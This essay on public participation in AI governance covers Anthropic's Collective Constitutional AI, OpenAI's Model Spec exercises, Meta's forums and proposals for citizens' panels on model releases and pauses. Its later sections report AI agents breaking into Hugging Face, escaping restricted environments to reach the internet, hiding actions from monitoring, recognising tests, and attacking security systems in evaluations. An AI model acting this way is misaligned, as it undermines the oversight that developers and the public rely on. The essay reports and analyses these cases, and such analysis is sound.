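Members of the climate convention could judge Macron's response against his promise. AI developers have been asking the public how their systems should behave since at least 2022, but they have mostly promised only to listen. The company that asks also builds the product and decides what to do with the answers.

### A constitution made from public votes

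Anthropic ran the best-documented exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that designs ways for the public to influence technology. The exercise used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a language model on a written list of principles called a constitution. For each training prompt, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the model in training learns to give answers of the preferred kind. The principles are in plain English, so people outside the company can write them. Anthropic's employees had written the principles for Claude, the company's chatbot, and Anthropic's post on the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives this "outsized role" as the reason for asking other people.

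The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, sex, income and region. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it, because pilots without the screening had produced confused, off-topic statements. In their paper on the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far fewer people discuss a product with friends or family than have heard of it, so the sample was probably much more interested in AI than the general public.

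Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss anything with one another, although Anthropic's post calls the exercise an "online deliberation process".

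The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and ideas it thought technically impossible, which left 275 statements. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023. AI agents can now send emails, so a moderator could no longer reject the statement as impossible, and whether agents should report crimes is a question of values.

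### Choosing the principles

Polis sorted the participants by how they voted into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These figures include some participants whose responses the researchers later discarded.) The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. A statement backed by 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one scored 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and just missed, even though about 86% of all participants agreed with it. This was much stricter than a simple majority, since a statement needed at least 72% support in each group to pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper on how developers train models, nevertheless cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

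The main weakness of Collective Constitutional AI is that it drops the questions on which people disagree. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement won enough agreement to be included, so the constitution has no principle on the subject and the model's behavior there depends on its other training.

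The threshold was also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements from the public until they had 95 as well, because they worried that training might fail on a document of a very different length. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, a public statement would have needed a higher score to be included.

The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic says it is not sure merging was the right choice, since keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion. All the principles had equal weight, and there was no guidance for resolving conflicts between them.

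About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

### Comparing the two models

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model it has since replaced.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
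|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. A gap of 22 means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap "only just" statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reported no significant difference. (Their results table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but their text treats the higher score as the better one.)

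The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which includes questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with particularly large reductions on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference as "clear but small". Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can improve a model. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and one bias test, and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle on accessibility themselves.

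The public's model also matched American political opinion slightly less well than the other model, by two to three points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, which would fit the public's preference for impartiality. They did not measure whether either model followed its constitution, and their evidence that the models did so comes from examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

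### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic trained both models for research and had not committed to using the public's constitution in its products. However, when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, the company reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the exercise.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it after consulting Claude and a few outside experts, and Claude's tens of millions of users had no say. Landemore is campaigning for a constitution that the public helps to write. She also reports that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The respondents were customers rather than a sample of the public.

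### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

*Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from OpenAI's non-profit arm for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Teams had to involve at least 500 participants each and publish a report about three months after OpenAI chose them. The results were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

OpenAI wrote in its call for grant applications that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it limited the grants to how models behave, because it could test a proposed rule by comparing a model that followed the rule with one that didn't. It also encouraged teams to avoid yes-or-no questions. Whether to release a particular model is a yes-or-no question and isn't about how a model behaves, so it would have been a poor fit.

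OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) lists lessons from ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. If views on releasing a model change as often, a panel should probably vote twice, some days apart, before anyone treats the result as settled. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported. But in each of its sessions, a small group thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and was outvoted.

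OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models. The team's work has centred on the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes, though the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec or talk to one another. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four prepared answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model separately ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

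OpenAI concluded that people "largely agree with the Spec", which is more than the study can support. Participants agreed with one model's reading of the Spec when judging answers that OpenAI had prepared. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had earlier been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced its readings. If the 80% agreement figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%.

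Where participants and the ranking model disagreed, either a researcher or another AI model drafted a change to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided whether to adopt it. Nobody asked the participants whether the drafts reflected their views. LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, reports that OpenAI adopted a clarification on political content, declined a change on political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off one on erotica for adults. The reviewers may well have been right to decline the change on tailored political content, because they were worried about mass manipulation, which participants judging single answers had no reason to consider.

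Public input had the least influence on the most important rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, and the rules at the top of the Model Spec include the safety limits that users can't override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that staff from across the company approve the final text. It also distinguishes the Model Spec from the Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The 2025 exercise did not cover the framework, which bears much more directly on whether OpenAI releases a model.

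### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used deliberative polls. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality and involved more than 6,300 people in 32 countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The second, which Meta organised with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023, was about AI chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reported the results six months later.

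The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. People sign up for these panels themselves, so recruitment did not start from a random sample of the population. A third were interested in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part. The other 1,502 interested people formed a control group, and 1,108 of them completed the final survey. Everyone in both groups had wanted to come, so the comparison between them is fair, but it leaves out the two thirds who were not interested.

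Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, sex and education, and consider them valid for each country's whole population. One figure suggests that the results on attitudes to technology are not valid for the whole population.

In the United States, 59.5% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier, so the participants were probably much more enthusiastic about AI than other Americans.

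Participants in Meta's exercise considered what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. They came from four countries that Meta chose, all of which have many Meta users, and met online for a weekend in groups of ten. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had stayed quiet. Panels of experts who disagreed with one another answered the groups' questions, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials. The participants rated 38 proposals, on questions such as whether chatbots should disclose that they are chatbots and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships.

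Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. The share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points. These figures compare only the participants before and after the forum, so they don't separate its effect from other causes. Members of the Belgian and Swiss panels, which were not convened by chatbot owners, also left with a better opinion of AI.

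A third forum, in 2024, considered how AI agents should interact with users and personalise what they do for each one. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, has said that the forums' feedback "helps inform how we innovate". Stanford's summary of the 2023 results mentions no change to a Meta product, and Sherman's statement does not establish that there was one. Landemore wants Meta to replace these "one-off pilots" with a permanent institution.

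### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. If half the participants came from each country, the margin of error for each was about six percentage points.

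Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. After deliberating, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as the user's approval before the agent finalises an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms over agents that guess. These findings probably suited the sponsors, since an agent that asks before spending money is also easier to sell.

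Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials, and some also served as expert speakers. One of these organisations, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also advising the companies on the forum. This overlap is not serious misconduct, but a briefing for a binding vote would need more independent reviewers. Stanford has announced a second forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

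### Which exercises were deliberation

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the question | Discussion among participants | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 in the US | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | None | A research model; one principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Meta, with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team | Yes, with expert panels | Informs Meta's work |
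| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | OpenAI | None | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Stanford and the companies | Yes, with expert panels | Informs the companies' work |

The two Stanford exercises were deliberative polls, while OpenAI's was a survey with unusually detailed questions. Collective Constitutional AI falls between the two, because participants could vote on one another's ideas but did not have to answer objections. Huang and colleagues accept that real discussion might have produced a more reflective result. The ten OpenAI grants funded a mix of surveys and discussions.

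All four companies or groups of companies could ignore the result of their exercise. On the Democracy Levels scale, the exercises reached at most level 1, where a public process informs a decision somebody else makes.

### The charge of borrowed legitimacy

Critics suspect that such exercises give a company the appearance of public approval while it keeps all the power. VentureBeat asked whether OpenAI's grant programme was more than PR, and OpenAI's own call for applications had already listed "participation washing" as something that can undermine a democratic process. The suspicion is reasonable because companies can benefit from appearing to have public approval. Germann's survey experiment found that a decision process seemed considerably more legitimate when it involved a panel. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* told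 companies that the forum would improve "product market fit" and help to build "trust and legitimacy with users".

The companies also have a decent case. Somebody has to decide how a chatbot behaves, and the usual alternative is for employees to decide without asking anyone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of the crowdworkers whose ratings otherwise shape a model. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their data, and Anthropic listed its own doubtful decisions at some length, so anyone can compare what participants wanted with what the company did, as Lafont's contestatory use of panels requires. A company that only wanted an endorsement would have had little reason to make that comparison so easy.

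Huang and colleagues avoided presenting the participants' views as the will of the American public and warned that their work could do harm if people thought the method suitable for organisational or governance decisions. OpenAI listed "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations of its 2025 exercise, mainly because people find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps.

The critics are right about power, though, because participants had less control in exercises that could have more effect on a real product. In Collective Constitutional AI, a formula applied to the votes determined most of the constitution's content, but the public never used the resulting model. OpenAI's staff decided on every change to the Model Spec, which governs products with hundreds of millions of users. It is harder to show that any company set out to gain legitimacy from public input, and none of these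 accounts describes the public's answers as permission to release anything.

A company could easily answer the charge by committing itself before the vote. It might promise to put any rule with at least 75% support into the next version of its constitution unless it publishes its reasons for refusing within a month. That would be level 2 on the same scale, and the company would keep a veto. Landemore advised OpenAI on its grants and thinks that they "never amounted to anything close" to what the company could have done. She still wants the developers to host the first stage of a global consultation, because no government can reach as many people. Without such a commitment, that stage would repeat the same exercise with many more people.

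### Whether any exercise covered release or a pause

None of these exercises asked whether a company should release a model or pause its development. Huang and colleagues state that theirs did not address governance decisions, and the other three were about how chatbots and agents should behave once in use. The Industry-Wide Forum came closest, because its participants attached conditions to agents' riskier uses. These conditions resemble limits that a panel sets in advance, but no company has to observe them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, which announced the organisation's part in the forum, concedes that "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made".

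Anthropic's method would work badly for a release decision. Suppose that 70% of one group and 40% of the other want a company to release a model, and everyone else wants it to wait. Release scores 0.28 and waiting scores 0.18, both far below the 0.723 needed to pass, so the company carries on with whatever it had planned. The method did well in 2023 because participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should talk to them.

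A deliberative poll would at least measure support for each option. Meta's forum included 1,545 people in four countries, with control groups and opposing experts, and a developer could use the same format to ask about releasing a model. It would first have to be willing to ask the public a question whose answer might lead it to give up a product.

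## Which frontier AI decisions a panel could take in time

Even a developer willing to let the public decide would have to wait for a panel's answer. The French climate convention met over nine months and the Belgian panel on AI over about two, after organisers had recruited the members. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, repaired its systems and resumed training within 11 days.

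### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company meant to release, and says its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

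About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Training restarted on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

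Anthropic insisted in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. At the end of that month it reported having paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him. (Some accounts describe a pause in releases as well, but only the training delay has a stated length.)

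| Step | Length | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | 14 days | 18 August |
| OpenAI goes from suspecting that Astra is Critical to clearing it for release | 25 days | 7 August and 1 September |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 11 days | Start: within a week. End: 22 days late |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, then releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days | 28 September and 17 November |
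| Anthropic delays its next model's training | At least six weeks | 30 November |

It would have been hard to recruit and convene a new panel within any of these intervals. EPFL's assembly met for only four days, but its organizers first had to send invitations and hold a second lottery.

The intervals measure how quickly the companies chose to act, though, and OpenAI could have kept its training paused until Christmas. Competition from rivals was the main obstacle to a longer pause. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A law that stopped all of them at once would remove that pressure within one country. Investors may also be more patient than managers fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay, though one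 day's trading is weak evidence.

### Sorting the decisions

| Decision | Time available | Evidence likely to be secret | Where the relevant knowledge lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Months or years | Little | Largely a question of values |
| Approving a release | Weeks, or longer if the company gives early notice | Details of tests | Testers on the danger, everyone on the stakes |
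| Ordering a pause | Minutes in an emergency, months if planned | Security alerts | Security staff in an emergency |
| Ending a pause | As long as the pause can last | Weaknesses not yet repaired | Testers on the repairs, everyone on how sure to be |
| Diagnosing an incident | Hours to contain it, weeks to explain it | Logs and unrepaired flaws | Specialists |
| Reviewing conduct afterwards | Months | Internal messages | Lay judgment, with expert witnesses |

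*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post published two days before OpenAI's finding about Astra, similarly separates four tasks. It argues that assemblies should state society's values, including how much risk it will bear, and should later review whether institutions acted legitimately. In an emergency, officials should respond within bounds that an assembly helped to set beforehand. Experts should diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis is urgent, needs specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

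Xiyue's example of a panel deciding on values is the French climate convention, but the prime minister had given its members their emissions target. The convention is good evidence that a panel can apply values to a goal someone else has set, but weaker evidence that a panel can decide how much danger to accept. A panel might call a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe intolerable one day and approve a medical model with the same risk the next. Organisers should ask the panel both questions and let its members resolve the conflict.

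The panel would also have to decide what happens when testers can't estimate the risk. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In OpenAI's favor, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems in tests that tempted models to do so instead of their assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of cases. That result is less reassuring if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Lay people can't settle how much less, but they can decide in advance whether a model should stay unreleased when independent testers can't determine whether it is safe. Landemore and Tang propose that an assembly should set the pace of frontier AI. A panel could do this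 in time too, because a pace is a standing rule that takes months to write and then lasts.

There are good reasons to leave diagnosis to experts, but urgency is the weakest of them. Containing an incident is urgent. OpenAI's security staff have to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Explaining an incident takes much longer. OpenAI published its technical report on the July break-in on 26 August, about six weeks afterwards. A panel could have met in that time, but it would not have found the causes through discussion. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that OpenAI's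 own training had inadvertently reinforced some of the agents' behavior.

Xiyue doesn't specify whose experts should do the diagnosing. A company that investigates its own accident has reasons to stop early, so a panel could usefully require an outside investigator, even though the panel can't do the investigation itself.

Time is less of a problem than hindsight when a panel reviews a decision after it is made. If two companies skip the same safety check and only one model escapes, a panel will probably judge the unlucky company more harshly, so its mandate should require it to consider what the managers knew when they decided. Xiyue wants assemblies both to set the norms and to judge conduct against them. It would be better to draw a new panel for the second task, because people who wrote a rule may be reluctant to find it at fault. The reviewers would also need a legal right to documents,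 because otherwise they might never learn of some decisions.

### Releases and the end of a pause

Approving a release and ending a pause appear nowhere among Xiyue's four tasks, though they are the decisions for which authorization matters most.

A panel can have more time than the 25 days Astra's clearance took, because companies choose their own release dates. A statute could require a company to notify the convenor when it starts training a model. The organisers could then recruit members and brief them on the general issues during training, leaving only the test results, the hearing and the vote for the end. Convening a panel for every version would be unmanageable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November and began offering a conversational version of Sol six days later. The mandate would have to define which changes make a model new enough to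 need a panel.

A decision to end a pause gives a panel even more time, because the pause can continue until the panel has voted. OpenAI's September pause is a good test case. The company had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, but told the public only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

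A panel could not have judged the repairs, but it could have asked whether anyone outside the company had checked them, and kept the pause in place until someone had. However, if a company needed a panel's approval to end a pause it had begun voluntarily, managers would hesitate to begin one, or would call it something else. The rule should therefore cover pauses that a regulator orders or a statute triggers, and leave companies free to end their own.

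### Standing assemblies and members on call

A permanent panel saves the time of setting one up. East Belgium, the small German-speaking region of Belgium, has had a permanent system since 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, chooses topics and convenes a separate assembly of up to 50 randomly selected people for each. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. Paris created a permanent assembly in 2021, with 100 members chosen by lottery. They can draft bills for the city council, which passed one on homelessness in 2024. In both places elected politicians keep the final vote, so neither body can authorize anything alone.

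East Belgium's model would help an AI panel only a little, since it still needs a new assembly for each topic. The Paris model is faster because its members are already in place. But people who spend a year or more on AI will become less like the public they were drawn from, and companies will have time to get to know them.

A country could also keep a pool of trained members on call, for example by training 1,000 randomly selected people for a few days each year and drawing 100 of them when a decision comes up. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Any 14-day period includes four weekend days, as many as EPFL's members met for. A panel with a veto could therefore hear evidence and vote during the wait if Anthropic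 handed over its test results on the first day. An 11-day pause would probably be too short, since it might contain only one full weekend.

Short notice would skew who attended. EPFL's organisers gave people more warning than pool members would get, and still found that few were both interested and free on all four days. If 40% of a 1,000-person pool could attend, there would be 400 people for 100 seats. That is enough to meet most quotas, but few of the 400 would be shift workers or parents of small children. A legal right to time off, as for jury service, would help more of them attend. Nobody has yet tried a pool of this kind on a decision about AI.

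### Limits set in advance

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that limits set in advance can work quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards. When testers suspected that Astra had reached that level, managers already had a rule to follow. A panel could write such a rule, and a regulator could apply it within hours.

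A panel's rule would have to be harder to change than OpenAI's framework. Rodriguez notes that the company amended the framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

The Critical threshold also did not cover the event that caused the alarm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, neither of which OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. Astra was the first model to get that label. A panel that based its limits only on ability could make the same mistake. It might instead write a rule about outcomes, such as an automatic halt whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands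 of security incidents. A halt for each would amount to a permanent pause. The members would have to decide how serious an incident must be to trigger a halt, and they would need specialists to explain what the categories meant.

A panel could decide about defaults with much less help. The 30-minute rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, which causes some needless interruptions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring behind it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Lay people can judge whether that is worthwhile and whether the figure should be 40%.

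Both leading companies have proposed limits that leave gaps of this kind. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block releases, training and internal use when the risk is unacceptable, but somebody has to define "unacceptable". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It matters a great deal who may relax those limits. A panel could supply the definition and reserve the power to loosen it, while a regulator could still tighten it in an emergency.

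### Frazier's AI Constitution Council

The most detailed American design for a standing panel on AI is narrower. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposed a "People's AI Constitution Council" that would choose the written principles developers use to train their models.

1. A lottery selects 100 people from across the country for two-year terms.
2. Before their term starts, they spend three months learning the basics of AI and the latest thinking on model constitutions. Experts from government and industry write the material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would probably vet it.
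3. Developers, non-profit organisations and university programmes submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. CAISI analyses the submissions for gaps and undue risks but has no vote.
5. The Council selects three constitutions, which stay in force for two years.
6. If AI abilities outgrow one of them, CAISI can reconvene the Council and suggest amendments. Later Councils can keep, amend or replace what they inherit.

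Developers could ignore all three constitutions and lose only their federal contracts. Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business, and thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

The Council never has to act in a hurry, and when something changes, its trained members are already in office. Choosing among finished texts is also quicker than drafting one, and it avoids a drafting process that lawyers and officials could steer, as advisers partly did in France. But members can choose only from the texts submitted. If every serious submission comes from a developer, the Council may approve each company's existing constitution and change nothing. CAISI would also have considerable influence, since it would help to write the lessons, assess the submissions and decide when circumstances justified a review.

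The constitutions would help little with release decisions. A model can follow its principles and still be dangerous if someone steals its weights and retrains it. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorized behavior. A constitution can tell a model to stay within its instructions, but testers still have to find out whether it does.

American law may also be an obstacle. Two months after proposing the Council, Frazier co-wrote an article arguing that regulating the contents of such documents conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, list federal procurement rules among the government's efforts to dictate models' values. A condition on the government's own purchases is probably easier to defend than a command to every developer, particularly when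 sellers can choose among three texts. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, extend the purchasing argument to states and courts that already use AI. California, for example, offered state employees an assistant called Poppy in 2025.

### Confidential evidence

A panel needs less secret information than one might expect. OpenAI announced that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The attack code should stay secret, but panel members could judge the stakes without it. Disclosing other facts, such as the date OpenAI resumed training, would have endangered nobody, yet the public learned them three weeks late. A company will tend to call both kinds of information sensitive, so someone outside the company has to decide what members may see.

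American courts already let jurors without security clearances decide criminal cases that involve classified documents. A judge examines the originals in private and can allow the lawyers to give the jury a summary. A judge could do the same for a panel after hearing from the company and from critics who had seen the originals. But criminal trials are mostly open, so outsiders can check what persuaded the jury. A panel that heard its decisive evidence in private could not give the public its reasons, and Lafont's contestatory use of panels depends on those reasons. The members should at least publish the facts they relied on, in as much detail as the judge allows.

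The American federal grand jury is a closer parallel because it is a standing panel with a power of consent. Its 16 to 23 members serve for up to 18 months, hear evidence in secret and must normally approve a serious federal charge before prosecutors can take it to trial. They very rarely refuse, largely because the prosecutor chooses the evidence and no defence lawyer is in the room. An AI panel that heard only from the company would probably refuse just as rarely, and the consequences would be worse because no trial would test its decision before the model reached users.

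The panel would also have to keep its vote secret for financial reasons. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since 19 November, and a vote to block its next model would move the price. The panel's hundred members, and perhaps some of their relatives, would know the result before investors did. They would have to be barred from trading shares in AI companies, and the convenor would have to publish the result within minutes of the count.

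### Lobbying, bribes and threats

A lottery keeps organised groups from filling the seats, but it doesn't protect the panel from outside influence once the members' names are known. Suppose a company needs 75 votes from a panel of 100 and has 70, so it has to win over five more members. In a standing assembly with two-year terms, it has up to two years to find out who they are and what they want. If the organisers instead draw the panel from a pool of 1,000 a few days before the hearing, the company would have to win over about 50 people in the pool to expect five of them on the panel. A pool is therefore safer than a standing assembly as well as cheaper, though its members would still need to declare any gifts or job offers.

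Blocking a release is easier under the same rule. If 80 members are in favour, opponents need to change the votes of only six. A rival company or a foreign government might want to do this, and so might someone who sincerely believes the model will kill people and considers a threatening letter a small wrong by comparison.

A secret ballot makes bribes and threats less useful, because nobody can check how a member voted. Withholding members' names helps too, and American judges have withheld jurors' names in organised crime trials. But outsiders then can't check whether the members resemble the public or whether one of them used to work for the company. The independent observers could see the full list while everybody else got only statistics about the members, and the convenor could release the names some years later.

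If tampering compromises a panel's vote, it is better to dismiss the panel and draw another 100 people from the pool, while the model stays unreleased for the two or so weeks the new panel needs. Letting a regulator decide alone would resemble a last resort in English law, which allows a judge to try a case without a jury if there is a serious danger of jury tampering. The first such criminal trial took place in 2010, after an earlier trial over a robbery at Heathrow had collapsed. For an AI panel, handing the decision to a regulator would reward intimidation by anyone who expected the regulator to be more favourable than the panel. Treating a compromised vote as a refusal would reward people who wanted the model blocked.

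## National panels, a global assembly and people outside the vote

Suppose the United States requires a panel of 100 Americans to approve each frontier model before release. A criminal in any country could use an approved model to attack a hospital in another. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the model caused a catastrophe that harmed everyone alike, about 96% of the victims would have had no chance of a seat on the panel and no vote for the legislature that created it.

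The people who vote may also gain more from the release than the people who don't. Suppose that Americans would get 30% of the benefits of releasing a model early (an invented figure) but suffer 4% of the harm if it turned out to be dangerous. Suppose too that the worldwide loss from a dangerous release is 1,000 times the loss from delay, and that tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. A panel that counted everybody's interests would wait for the tests if the chance of danger was above 0.1%, while one that counted only American interests would wait if it was above about 0.74%. Real members would probably care somewhat about foreigners, and the convenor could instruct them to. But the politicians who give the panel its authority answer only to American voters.

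### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. It is the obvious basis for a foreigner's claim to a vote on an American AI model. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include, though he found it less compelling on closer examination.

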